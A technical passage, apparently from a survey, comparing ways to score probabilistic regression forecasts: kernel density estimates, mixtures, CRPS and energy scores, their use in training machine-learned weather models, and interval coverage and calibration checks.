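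Choosing the bandwidth by maximising the likelihood of the samples under their own KDE drives it to zero, because every sample sits at the centre of its own bump. *Kernel Density Estimation-Based Markov Models with Hidden State* (2018) gives the standard remedy of leaving out each sample's own bump when scoring it. Bengio and colleagues instead describe tuning the bandwidth on the likelihood of a validation set. Tuning on validation data can repair a bad forecast. If a network always returns the same number for a given input, and so expresses no uncertainty, its KDE is a single Gaussian around that number, and tuning on real targets sets the width to the network's typical error. The network then gets the NLL of a well-chosen constant variance, although it supplied no variance.

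Smoothing also changes which forecast gets the best score. With many samples, the KDE approaches the forecast blurred by the kernel, whose variance is the forecast's variance plus $h^2$. If the truth is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the bandwidth is fixed at 0.5, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a standard deviation of 0.87. The log score is therefore still proper for the blurred density but not for the forecast itself. *FlowATC* treats its KDE score as approximate rather than exactly proper. With 20 samples in two dimensions, its bandwidth rule raises the variance by about 37% in every direction. It also sets a minimum bandwidth of 50 metres, because samples collapsed onto one point could otherwise reach an NLL of minus infinity.

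A nearest-neighbour estimate lets the width adapt to the samples. It finds the distance $r_k$ from the observed target to the $k$-th closest sample and divides the share of samples inside that radius by the volume they occupy:

$$\hat p(y) = \frac{k}{n V_d\, r_k^d},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions (2 for a single output). If ten of 1,000 sampled bus journeys lie within a quarter of a minute of the observed one, the density is $10/(1000 \times 0.5) = 0.02$ per minute. The estimate follows narrow peaks well, but it isn't a proper density. Far from all the samples, $r_k$ is roughly the distance to the cloud, so with one output the estimate falls off only as one over that distance, and its integral is infinite. Small values of $k$ also flatter the model. On average the log-density comes out about 0.58 nats too high with $k = 1$ and 0.05 too high with $k =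 10$, even where the true density is flat around the outcome.

### Four ways to use posterior draws

Krüger and colleagues made the most careful comparison of the alternatives, for Bayesian forecasts of a single number. Their starting point is a Markov chain that produces draws $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ of a model's parameters, each of which gives a conditional density for the target. A forecaster can work with the parameter draws directly, or draw one target $X_i$ from each conditional density and keep only the targets. They considered four approximations to the exact predictive distribution:

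- The mixture averages the conditional densities, as the mixture NLL does.
- The empirical distribution gives each sampled target a probability of $1/m$, which rules out the log score.
- The KDE smooths the sampled targets with a Gaussian kernel and Silverman's bandwidth.
- The Gaussian approximation takes its mean and variance from the sampled targets.

They call an approximation consistent, relative to a given score, if its expected score approaches that of the exact predictive distribution as the chain gets longer. This separates errors in the model's forecast from errors in computing that forecast, which both affect a test score. The Gaussian approximation is not consistent under the log score unless the predictive distribution is Gaussian. For the mixture, they could prove consistency only if the predictive density is continuous and positive on a bounded interval and the conditional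 densities are continuous, though they believe weaker conditions would suffice. The KDE also needs technical conditions on the kernel, the bandwidth and the dependence between successive draws, which are difficult to check in practice. One difficulty is that the KL divergence is very sensitive to the tails, where a KDE has few samples.

Their simulation imitates the dependent draws of a real chain. Each draw is a standard deviation $\theta_i$, the conditional density is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\theta_i$, and the exact predictive distribution is a Student's t with 14 degrees of freedom. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mixture was far closer to the exact distribution than the other three. Under the log score, a mixture of 50 draws had a lower median divergence than a KDE built on 20,000. Under the CRPS, the mixture needed 150 draws to do the same. The KDE's log score also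 varied widely between repetitions, even with large samples.

In a second test, on real data, Krüger and colleagues forecast the quarterly growth of US gross domestic product over 74 quarters, from 1996 to 2014, with a model whose error variance switches between two states. They ran 16 chains from different random seeds and kept 40,000 draws from each. A good approximation should give nearly the same average score for every chain. The mixture's scores varied least between chains at every sample size and tended to be the best. The KDE did poorly with small samples, and its scores differed substantially between chains.

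Limited storage can also determine which estimator to use. Many researchers keep only every tenth draw or so, and Krüger and colleagues found that keeping 4,000 of 40,000 draws reduced the mixture's accuracy a little and the KDE's much more. They recommend thinning only for someone who needs a small sample and will use the mixture.

The simulation favours the mixture in one respect, because all of its conditional densities have the same centre. They therefore overlap heavily, and a few of them approximate the average well. The exact distribution is so close to normal that a single Gaussian with the right mean and variance loses only about 0.004 nats. The experiment therefore measures how efficiently each method uses its draws, and gives little guidance on predictive distributions with several peaks.

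### Why a known density helps

The mixture has an advantage because it uses each conditional density in full, whereas a KDE uses only one target drawn from each density and smooths these points to estimate the curve. Bengio and colleagues observe that, in generative models, each conditional mean can summarise a very large number of samples. The mixture also needs no bandwidth, since the model's specified noise sets the width of each bump, so it avoids the bias that KDE smoothing introduces.

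Most Bayesian neural networks and ensembles for regression have a known conditional density, because training them required an observation model. If a network outputs a mean and a variance, sampling targets and fitting a kernel density estimate (KDE) discards information about the density that then has to be estimated from the samples. A KDE is worth considering only for a model that produces samples but no density, or for a complicated function of the output, such as the arrival time of an aircraft whose position the network predicts.

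The mixture has limits of its own. *Laplace Redux* (2021) notes that its error falls only as $1/\sqrt{S}$ with the number of weight samples $S$, and that 10 or 20 samples are nonetheless standard. Whether so few suffice depends on how far the members disagree. Suppose that their means for each of $d$ outputs vary independently with variance $\tau^2$, that the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the outcome falls in the middle. With $r = \tau^2/\sigma^2$, the variance of the averaged density, relative to its squared mean, is

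$$\frac{1}{S}\left[\Big(\frac{1+r}{\sqrt{1+2r}}\Big)^{d} - 1\right].$$

For ten outputs whose noise has the same standard deviation as the disagreement, the bracket is 3.2, and 20 samples give a typical error of about 40% in the density. If the noise has a tenth of the standard deviation of the disagreement, the bracket is about 340 million, and the estimate depends on whether any of the few samples happens to lie near the outcome. A real network's outputs usually vary together, which makes the problem less severe.

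Agrawal and Domke (2025), in *Understanding the difficulties of posterior predictive estimation*, show more generally that the signal-to-noise ratio of this average can be extremely low even when the posterior is exact. The ratio can fall rapidly as the test data differ more from the training data, as the number of latent variables grows, or as the test set grows relative to the training set. The difference between test and training data matters most for uncertainty benchmarks, because researchers often choose unusual test inputs for them. A poor mixture NLL on such inputs may mean that the model forecast badly, or only that the researchers drew too few samples.

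### The limit on dimension

The KDE deteriorates much faster as the number of outputs grows. Smoothing over a width $h$ distorts the density by an amount proportional to $h^2$, so the squared error from blurring grows as $h^4$. The number of samples near any point is proportional to $nh^d$, and the variance of the estimate is proportional to the inverse of that. The total,

$$h^4 + \frac{1}{nh^d},$$

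is smallest, up to constants, when $h$ is proportional to $n^{-1/(4+d)}$. The error is then proportional to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$. With one output and 1,000 samples this is $1000^{-4/5} = 0.004$. Ignoring the constants, matching that error takes the following numbers of samples:

| Outputs | Samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 250 million |

For Atila and Spence's building, which has 40 outputs, a kernel density estimate would need about $10^{26}$ samples. This number is rough, because the constants also depend on the dimension and on the shape of the density. Tuning the bandwidth wouldn't help much, since the calculation already assumes the best one.

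Trajectory forecasters avoid the problem by scoring each time step separately. A path across the ground with $T$ time steps has $2T$ coordinates. *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (2019) calls the likelihood of the whole path infeasible to estimate from samples unless $T$ is very small, and recommends averaging the log-likelihoods of the individual positions. Each estimate is then two-dimensional, but the score ignores how each position depends on the previous one. A model could predict paths on which a pedestrian alternates between the left and right pavements and still score well.

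*Trajectory Prediction with Latent Belief Energy-Based Model* (2021) ranks four models of pedestrian movement by this kind of KDE score. The averages run from 5.80 for the worst to $-0.74$ for the best, with the paper's own model second at $-0.01$. The other models' scores come from earlier publications, so the comparison is fair only if all four were scored with the same number of samples and the same bandwidth rule. The gap of 0.73 between the best two is about as much as the score in the two-peak example worsens when the number of samples falls from 1,000 to 20.

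*A Gentle Introduction and Tutorial on Deep Generative Models in Transportation Research* (2024) defines a variant that draws several sets of samples, computes the KDE score of each against the true path, and reports the best. This makes the score a worse measure, because picking the set after seeing the outcome rewards a model for producing sets that differ from one another, whether or not its forecast is accurate.

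### Rankings that the estimate gets wrong

A biased estimate could still be useful if it ranked models correctly. Researchers who build image generators tested this thoroughly, because for years they compared their models by Parzen window estimates. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge first fitted a Gaussian to 6-by-6-pixel patches, so that they knew the true log-likelihood. The Parzen window estimate remained far from the true value even with a very large number of samples.

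They then compared models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, by estimated log-likelihood, where higher is better. Real training images, used as samples from the true distribution, scored 243 nats. A generator that combined two kinds of network scored 282. The highest score, 313, went to a deliberately crude model that groups the training images into 10,000 clusters and returns one of the cluster averages at random. Its actual log-likelihood is minus infinity, since it can produce only 10,000 different images. It probably scored well because a new digit tends to lie closer to an average of similar digits than to any particular one, and a wide kernel supplies the variation that the model lacks. A network that returns a single number benefits from a tuned bandwidth in the same way. Theis and his co-authors concluded that researchers should avoid Parzen estimates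 unless an application specifically calls for such a loss.

The test had no exact likelihoods for the neural generators. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, estimated them much more accurately with annealed importance sampling. A KDE averages over random generator inputs, nearly all of which produce images unlike the test image. Annealed importance sampling also starts from random inputs, but moves them through 10,000 intermediate distributions towards inputs that could have produced the test image. The product of the density ratios between successive distributions is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood. In a check on simulated data, the estimated error was below 1 nat for five of the six generators and about 10 nats for the sixth.

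The six were a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a generative moment matching network (GMMN), each with 10 or 50 random inputs. Wu and colleagues gave the KDE a million samples per model, which took about as much computing time. The average log-likelihoods, in nats, were:

| Model | Annealed importance sampling | KDE |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, 50 inputs | 991 | 351 |
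| VAE, 10 inputs | 705 | 409 |
| GAN, 50 inputs | 627 | 300 |
| GMMN, 50 inputs | 593 | 277 |
| GMMN, 10 inputs | 347 | 263 |
| GAN, 10 inputs | 329 | 260 |

Both methods tend to underestimate the log-likelihood, so the higher estimate is almost certainly more accurate. The KDE ranked the smaller VAE above the larger one, although the larger was nearly 300 nats better. It also estimated the benefit of a larger GMMN at 15 nats instead of 247. Adding samples barely helped. Because the KDE is least accurate with narrow kernels, it also biased bandwidth selection towards wide kernels.

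Annealed importance sampling is still used, for instance in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024), but it does not avoid the Gaussian assumption. A GAN's output has no density of its own, so Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise of fixed variance to it. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, considers this the method's key drawback. For a BNN, the method would have to search over the weights and run new chains for every test point.

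Even when the conditional density is known, the simple average is inaccurate at this scale. Bengio and colleagues applied it to three older kinds of image model on black-and-white MNIST digits. With 150,000 samples it gave log-likelihoods of $-132$ for a deep Boltzmann machine, $-170$ for a restricted Boltzmann machine and $-325$ for a deep belief network. Annealed importance sampling gave $-76.5$, $-64.1$ and $-57$, ranking the models in the opposite order. Part of the error comes from Markov chains that explore well-trained models slowly. On a model with five hidden units, by contrast, the simple average came within 0.5 nats of the exact value with 30,000 samples.

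These experiments concern images with hundreds of pixels, while most regression benchmarks have one output. Roordink and Hess (2024), in *Scoring rule nets*, encountered the problem on regression tasks with 2 to 48 outputs, such as the weight of a newborn together with the length of the pregnancy, or the concentrations of six air pollutants. Four of the methods they compared, including a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method, do not predict an explicit density. Two earlier comparisons of such methods had still reported log scores, but Roordink and Hess found that the log score depended considerably on the density estimator applied to the forecasts, so they used scores computed from samples instead.

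## The case for scoring samples without a density

Roordink and Hess avoided having to choose a density estimator by using scores based on the distances from the samples to the outcome and between the samples. Such scores suit Bayesian networks and ensembles, whose predictions are often samples. For a single output, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which has long been a standard measure in weather forecasting.

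### The CRPS in two forms

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the forecast gives to outcomes up to $x$. The CRPS compares this curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value $y$. It also has an equivalent form in terms of distances:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int \big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx \;=\; \mathbb{E}|X-y|-\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. If the score were only the first distance, a forecaster would do best by putting all her probability on the median. The other term gives back half the average distance between draws, which makes it worthwhile to report honest uncertainty.

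Suppose a model samples bus journey times of 14, 16 and 31 minutes, and the real journey takes 30. Between 14 and 16 minutes, the forecast's cumulative distribution is 1/3 and the outcome's step function is 0, which contributes $(1/3)^2 \times 2 = 0.22$ to the score. The interval from 16 to 30 contributes $(2/3)^2 \times 14 = 6.22$, and the interval from 30 to 31 contributes $(1/3)^2 \times 1 = 0.11$. The total is 6.56 minutes. The distance form gives the same result. The samples are on average $(16+14+1)/3 = 10.33$ minutes from the outcome, and the average distance over the nine ordered pairs of samples is $68/9 = 7.56$. Subtracting half the second average from the first gives $31/3 - 34/9 = 6.56$.

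The proof that the CRPS is strictly proper takes one line. If outcomes follow a distribution with cumulative curve $G$, the step at $x$ equals 1 with probability $G(x)$, so the expected score is

$$\int G(x)\big(1-G(x)\big)\,dx+\int \big(F(x)-G(x)\big)^2\,dx.$$

The forecast affects only the last integral, which is zero only when $F = G$. The argument holds for every forecast with a finite mean, whether or not it has a density.

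Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, describe the CRPS in two other ways. It is the integral, over all thresholds $x$, of the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability for a yes-or-no event, here the event that the outcome is at most $x$. It is also twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels.

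An ensemble of Gaussian networks does not even need samples. Write $H(m,v) = m\,(2\Phi(m/\sqrt v)-1)+2\sqrt v\,\varphi(m/\sqrt v)$ for the mean absolute value of a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative function. Roordink and Hess use a known formula for Gaussian mixtures, which for $M$ equally weighted members becomes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(y-\mu_m,\sigma_m^2)-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m,l} H(\mu_m-\mu_l,\sigma_m^2+\sigma_l^2).$$

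For the three-member bus ensemble and a journey of 23 minutes, the exact formula gives the mixture a CRPS of 0.84 minutes, compared with 0.74 for the moment-matched Gaussian. Replacing the mixture with a Gaussian therefore changes the CRPS too, but the exact formula makes the replacement unnecessary.

### Scores for several outputs

The energy score extends the CRPS to vectors by replacing absolute differences with lengths:

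$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta(P,y)=\mathbb{E}\|X-y\|^{\beta}-\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<2.$$

Most people use $\beta = 1$, which is the CRPS when there is one output. The range excludes $\beta = 2$ because the spread then cancels out of the formula, leaving only the squared error of the forecast's mean.

A kernel score replaces the distance with another measure of dissimilarity $h$:

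$$S(P,y)=\mathbb{E}\,h(X,y)-\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,h(X,X').$$

A common choice is $h(x,x') = 1-\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/\lambda)$, built from the Gaussian kernel. The expected penalty for forecasting $P$ when the truth is $Q$ is then half the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them. The MMD, which statisticians devised to test whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution, compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets. For the CRPS, the expected penalty is the integral of $(F-G)^2$. Unlike the KL divergence, these penalties stay the same when forecast and truth are swapped. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, only kernel scores have this symmetry.

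The Gaussian kernel needs a length scale $\lambda$, and the ranking of forecasts can depend on it. The energy score doesn't need one, because changing units only multiplies every score by the same constant.

The variogram score checks dependence between outputs. For a vector with $d$ components it is

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(P,y)=\sum_{i,j=1}^{d} w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2,$$

with weights $w_{ij}\ge 0$ and a power $p>0$. Scheuerer and Hamill proposed it in 2015 because the energy score responds weakly to wrong correlations. It is proper but not strictly proper, since it uses only differences between components. A temperature map that is five degrees too warm everywhere gets the same variogram score as the correct map.

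| Score | Target | Strictly proper? |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | one number | yes, for forecasts with a finite mean |
| CRPS summed over components | vector | no, it ignores dependence |
| Energy score | vector | yes, for $0<\beta<2$ and a finite moment of order $\beta$ |
| Kernel score | vector or other object | depends on the kernel; yes for the Gaussian |
| Variogram score | vector | no, it ignores a constant shift |

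In the two-peak target with a linked second component, the truth is $(+1,+1)$ or $(-1,-1)$ with equal probability, ignoring the small noise. A forecast that draws the two signs independently puts a quarter of its probability on each of the four corners. Its summed CRPS is the same as the truth's, because each component on its own has the correct distribution. The energy score is 0.71 for the truth and 0.85 for the independent forecast. With $p=1$ and unit weights, the variogram score is 0 for the truth and 2 for the independent forecast, but it is also 0 for a forecast of $(+3,+3)$ or $(+1,+1)$. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (Kanazawa, 2025) plots three sets of 300 points that have the same distribution in each component but look very different as point clouds.

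Roordink and Hess propose a conditional CRPS, which scores the first output by its CRPS, then the second output by the CRPS of its forecast given the observed value of the first, and so on. In their small test with two outputs, it was more sensitive to a wrong correlation than either the energy score or the log score. However, it requires the conditional distributions, which samples alone do not provide.

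### Bias, cost and a small example

Given $M$ samples $x_1,\dots,x_M$, the obvious estimate of the energy score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\|x_m-y\|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m,l}\|x_m-x_l\|.$$

The double sum includes each sample's distance from itself, which is zero. On average, this makes the spread too small by a factor of $(M-1)/M$ and the score too high by $\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|/(2M)$. The "fair" version removes the bias by replacing $2M^2$ with $2M(M-1)$.

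Three sampled positions of an aircraft, in kilometres, are $(0,0)$, $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$, and its actual position is $(6,0)$. The samples are 6, 5 and 8 km from the actual position, an average of 6.33 km. The three pairs of samples lie 5, 5 and 10 km apart, and each pair counts twice, so the double sum is 40. The standard estimate of the energy score is $6.33-40/18 = 4.11$ km, and the fair estimate is $6.33-40/12 = 3.00$ km.

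The bias penalises wide forecasts more than narrow ones, so the standard estimate favours forecasts that are too narrow. If the truth is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the forecaster must submit ten random draws from a Gaussian, the best expected CRPS comes from a standard deviation of 0.82. With two draws, the best value is 0.38. Comparisons of methods with different numbers of samples should therefore use the fair version. The samples must also be draws of the target, because the networks' predicted means alone leave out the aleatoric noise.

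For one output, sorting the samples reduces the computing time from order $M^2$ to $M\log M$, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. Vectors have no natural order, so the energy score usually needs every pair. With 1,000 samples that is 499,500 distances per test input, which is practical in evaluation but harder to manage in training, where sampling is repeated. The estimate is an average of distances, so its error falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$ whatever the number of outputs, unlike that of a kernel density estimate.

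### The two-peak target again

In the one-dimensional case with peaks at $+1$ and $-1$ and noise of standard deviation 0.1, two draws from the true distribution lie about 0.11 apart on average if they share a peak and about 2 apart if they do not. The expected CRPS of the correct forecast is half the overall average distance, which is 0.53. A draw from the moment-matched Gaussian lies 1.17 from the outcome on average, and half the average distance between two of its own draws is 0.57, so its expected CRPS is $1.17 - 0.57 = 0.60$.

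Under the density-free score, the Gaussian is only 14% worse than the correct forecast. Under the NLL, the gap is 1.61 nats, which means the correct forecast typically gives the outcome five times as much density. Estimating the density-free score from samples can shrink the difference further. With 20 samples, the bias of the standard estimator raises the correct forecast's score by 0.026, which hides about a third of its advantage.

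The gap is small because the CRPS compares cumulative curves. The Gaussian has too little probability near $-1$ and too much just to the right of it, and these errors cancel as the curve accumulates them. Its cumulative curve is never more than 0.28 away from the true one, and the score squares that difference before integrating it. When the peaks are closer together, the errors cancel over a shorter distance. If the true density has small ripples around a smooth forecast, halving their width leaves the KL divergence unchanged but cuts the CRPS penalty to a quarter. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this in terms of frequencies. The CRPS weights each frequency $u$ of the density by $1/u^2$, so fine structure has little effect on the score.

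Misplaced peaks have a similar effect. A forecast with two peaks of the right width at $\pm 1.2$ instead of $\pm 1$, two noise standard deviations too far out, has an expected CRPS of 0.58, better than the Gaussian's. Its expected NLL is 1.81, worse than the Gaussian's 1.42, because outcomes rarely fall where it has much density. The two scores therefore rank these two wrong forecasts differently.

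### Finite values and large errors

The CRPS and the energy score are finite for every forecast with a finite mean. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a researcher can use it to compare an ordinary network with a Bayesian one. The scores also have the units of the target, which makes them easier to interpret than a log-likelihood in nats.

Scores computed from samples, such as the CRPS, barely reward the narrow spikes that lower the NLL without limit on rounded data. If journeys are recorded in whole minutes and twenty durations are equally likely, replacing a forecast that is flat within each minute with infinitely narrow spikes at the recorded values improves the expected CRPS by only 0.004 minutes.

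Outliers are the most common practical reason for preferring the CRPS. For a Gaussian forecast and an outcome $z$ standard deviations from the mean, the CRPS is

$$\sigma\Big[z\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big].$$

With $\sigma = 1$ the two scores compare as follows.

| Distance of the outcome | CRPS | Gaussian NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 9.44 | 50.9 |
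| 20 | 19.4 | 200.9 |

Doubling a large error doubles the CRPS and quadruples the NLL. For a Gaussian, the log score grows quadratically with the error, not exponentially, as Zheng and Sun (2024) state in *MVG-CRPS*. If one of 100 test outcomes lies 20 standard deviations from the predicted mean, it adds 2 nats to the average NLL, more than most differences reported in benchmarks.

The outlier affects training as well. Suppose 99% of the targets follow a standard normal and 1% lie at $+20$ or $-20$ with equal chance. The Gaussian with the best expected NLL has a standard deviation of 2.2, which is too wide for nearly all of the data. The Gaussian with the best expected CRPS has a standard deviation of 1.02, which fits the ordinary cases well but gives the outliers almost no probability. This is what the researcher wants if the outliers are faulty sensor readings, but if they are real accidents,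 training with the CRPS has made the network ignore them.

Outliers can also be handled by keeping the log score and switching to a Student's t density, under which the NLL of a distant outcome grows even more slowly than the CRPS. But a good value of either score doesn't guarantee that the forecast's tails are accurate. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a theorem that, for most scoring rules, a forecast can have quite different tails from the true distribution and still come arbitrarily close to the best expected score.

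The CRPS penalizes the same relative error more heavily when the target has a larger spread. If a forecaster doubles the true standard deviation $\sigma$, her expected CRPS rises by $0.09\sigma$, so the increase is ten times as large on a route where journey times have a standard deviation of ten minutes as on one where it is one minute. The expected NLL rises by 0.32 nats on both routes. An average CRPS over a dataset with very uneven noise therefore mostly reflects the noisy cases. Waghmare and Ziegel mention a scaled CRPS, by Bolin and Wallin, that corrects this.

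The CRPS also penalizes overconfidence less than underconfidence. Halving the predicted standard deviation raises the CRPS by only $0.05\sigma$, about half as much as doubling it does, whereas halving raises the NLL more than doubling does. A researcher mainly worried about overconfident networks therefore has a reason to prefer the NLL.

### Credit for near misses

The CRPS measures distance, so it gives a forecast credit for being nearly right. The log score cannot do this because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the forecast density at the observed value. Supporters of the CRPS see this credit as an advantage. For a passenger, larger forecast errors usually do have worse consequences.

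But this is a preference about errors, not a gain in accuracy. Both scores are strictly proper, so they differ only in how they rank wrong forecasts, and the right ranking depends on what the forecast is for. The CRPS integrates the Brier score over all thresholds with equal weight, so it suits a user who cares equally about every threshold.

The CRPS does not rank forecasts the way some users need. Suppose the two-peak target is the side on which a pedestrian will pass an obstacle, with the obstacle at 0. A forecast that is certain of 0 is always wrong and has an expected CRPS of 1.00. A forecast that is certain of $+1$ is right half the time but scores worse, at 1.04. Without noise the two would tie, because being moderately close to both possibilities scores the same as being right about one and far from the other. The noise slightly favours the forecast in the middle. A planner would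 want the opposite ranking. Pic and colleagues therefore advise using several scores, each chosen for a feature of the forecast that matters to the user.

### Machine-learned weather forecasting

Weather forecasting has made the most use of these scores, first to evaluate forecasts and later to train the networks that make them. Forecasters have run ensembles for three decades, starting a physical simulation many times from slightly different conditions to see how far the results diverge. The early neural networks that replaced the simulation were trained to minimise squared error, which blurs the maps because a storm forecast in the wrong place is penalised both where the network put it and where it occurred. Ensembles of these networks also had too little spread.

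In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 229 million parameters at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on the CRPS instead. The network takes Gaussian noise as an additional input, which adjusts the scaling inside its layers. In each training step, two or four copies with the same weights start from the same recorded weather, receive different noise and forecast the next six hours. The loss compares this ensemble with the weather that followed, separately for each variable at each grid point. Later in training, the network forecasts up to three days ahead by continuing from its own forecasts.

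A density would be hard to use at this scale. The finer of the two grids has 542,080 points, so a full Gaussian covariance matrix for a single variable would have about 147 billion distinct entries.

Training with so few samples makes the correction for bias essential, but the fair score has a flaw. If every member except one equals the outcome, the last member can take any value without changing the score. With two members, the fair CRPS is $\frac{1}{2}|x_2-y|-\frac{1}{2}|x_2-y| = 0$ whenever $x_1 = y$. The low numerical precision common in training makes such exact matches more likely. Lang and colleagues therefore use an "almost fair" score, 95% fair and 5% standard, which slightly penalizes the last member's distance from the outcome.

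From February to September 2024, the network's 50-member forecasts scored 5 to 20% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most upper-air variables. They scored worse at very high altitudes, and the rainfall forecasts were better for about eight days and worse towards day 15. Outside the tropics, the network's spread was too large for several variables, probably because it started from perturbations designed for the physical model. One 15-day forecast takes one to four minutes on a single graphics processor.

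This network is not strictly a Bayesian neural network, because it has one fixed set of weights and its randomness comes from the noise input. A Google DeepMind system comes closer. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) combine several trained models with learned random perturbations of each, and train on the CRPS at each location. They report state-of-the-art forecasts, including of cyclone tracks.

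The system captures how the weather at different places varies together, although its loss, a summed CRPS, scores each place separately and doesn't enforce this. *STIPP* (2026), on forecasts for weather stations in the French Alps, notes mounting evidence that this works for weather, but no fundamental guarantee. A likely reason it works is that Alet and colleagues' models use a single noise vector for the whole globe, so neighbouring places can't vary independently unless the network learns to make them do so.

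In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, ECMWF researchers Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) tested whether a score for whole maps would do better. They trained the same network on the almost fair CRPS, on an energy score over the entire map, and on an energy score over small neighbourhoods with a weak global term added. Outside the tropics, forecast skill was practically the same. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version did somewhat better and the global energy score somewhat worse. These conclusions held whether they judged the forecasts by the CRPS or by either energy score, so they can't be explained by each model doing best on its own training loss.

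The skill scores did not, however, reflect a difference in realism. In a further set of twelve smaller models, both the ordinary CRPS and the global energy score left the small-scale variability of the maps poorly constrained. Adding terms that score each spatial scale separately improved it considerably, and the weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the type of score. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the CRPS gave fine structure little weight. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) had introduced such a loss, which smooths the maps to different degrees and scores the differences between them. ECMWF's operational system now uses it. The climate model in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) adds an energy score on the map's wave components to a fair CRPS with two members. The energy score also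 prevented the collapse that the almost fair score guards against.

Training on the CRPS is attractive mainly because it makes forecasting fast. The trained network makes each forecast step in one pass, whereas a diffusion model, which generates a forecast by gradually removing noise, needs many. The choice of training method matters less for accuracy. NVIDIA's *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* found that one simple architecture worked well with CRPS training, with diffusion and with a related method called stochastic interpolants. The ECMWF experiments establish that distance-based scores can train excellent forecasters at a scale where densities are impractical. They did not include a network trained on a log-likelihood, so they do not establish that these scores would beat the NLL where both are available.

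## The case for judging intervals and coverage

A passenger can plan around a journey-time interval of 17 to 29 minutes that is meant to contain nine journeys in ten, and anyone can check that coverage by counting. She can do much less with a CRPS of 0.84 minutes. On this view, a good model is one whose regions contain the truth as often as stated and are as small as possible. Some supporters think the predictive distribution is unnecessary. Dewolf (2024) argues in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* that conformal prediction, which sets the size of a region from past errors, is the only framework that deserves the title "distribution-free".

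### Coverage, width and calibration

Suppose a model gives each test input $x_i$ an interval from $l(x_i)$ to $u(x_i)$ and promises that it contains the target with probability $1-\alpha$. Coverage is the share of targets that fall inside:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{l(x_i)\le y_i\le u(x_i)\}.$$

Researchers usually report coverage with the average width, the mean of $u(x_i)-l(x_i)$. A Gaussian forecast has a 90% interval of $\mu \pm 1.645\sigma$. For a forecast made of samples, the interval runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile of the samples, so computing coverage and width doesn't require a density.

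Checking coverage at only one level can mislead. When the moment-matched Gaussian forecasts the two-peak target, its 70% interval contains 66% of outcomes, which looks nearly right, but its 50% interval contains 0.1% and its 90% interval contains all of them. A calibration curve shows this by plotting actual coverage against nominal coverage at many levels. A calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. Valdenegro-Toro describes how to draw one from confidence intervals, and notes that the researcher has to choose the number of levels by hand.

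The probability integral transform (PIT) avoids that choice. It is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, $u_i = F(y_i \mid x_i)$. If the forecast is right and continuous, the PIT values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An outcome lies in the central 90% interval exactly when its PIT value lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so a histogram of PIT values contains the whole calibration curve. The histogram also shows what kind of error the model makes. Overconfident forecasts produce peaks at both ends, forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and forecasts that are too high produce a pile near 0.

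A model can pass all these checks and still give intervals too wide to be useful. Suppose a city has two equally busy bus routes. Journeys on one take 10 to 20 minutes and on the other 30 to 50, with all durations in each range equally likely. One forecaster ignores the route and always gives half her probability to each range. Her PIT values are perfectly uniform, and her 80% interval, from 12 to 46 minutes, contains exactly 80% of journeys on each route. A second forecaster, who looks at the route number, does equally well on these checks, but her intervals are 11 to 19 and 32 to 48 minutes, with an average width of 12 minutes instead of 34.

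Intervals from Bayesian networks and ensembles often miss their nominal coverage. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) measured the coverage of 90% forecasting intervals on seven time-series datasets. The average absolute error was 3.15 percentage points for its own compact Bayesian network, 3.32 for Bayes by Backprop, 4.89 for Monte Carlo dropout and 6.07 for deep ensembles. Monte Carlo dropout came closest to nominal coverage at the 70% level, so the ranking depended on the level.

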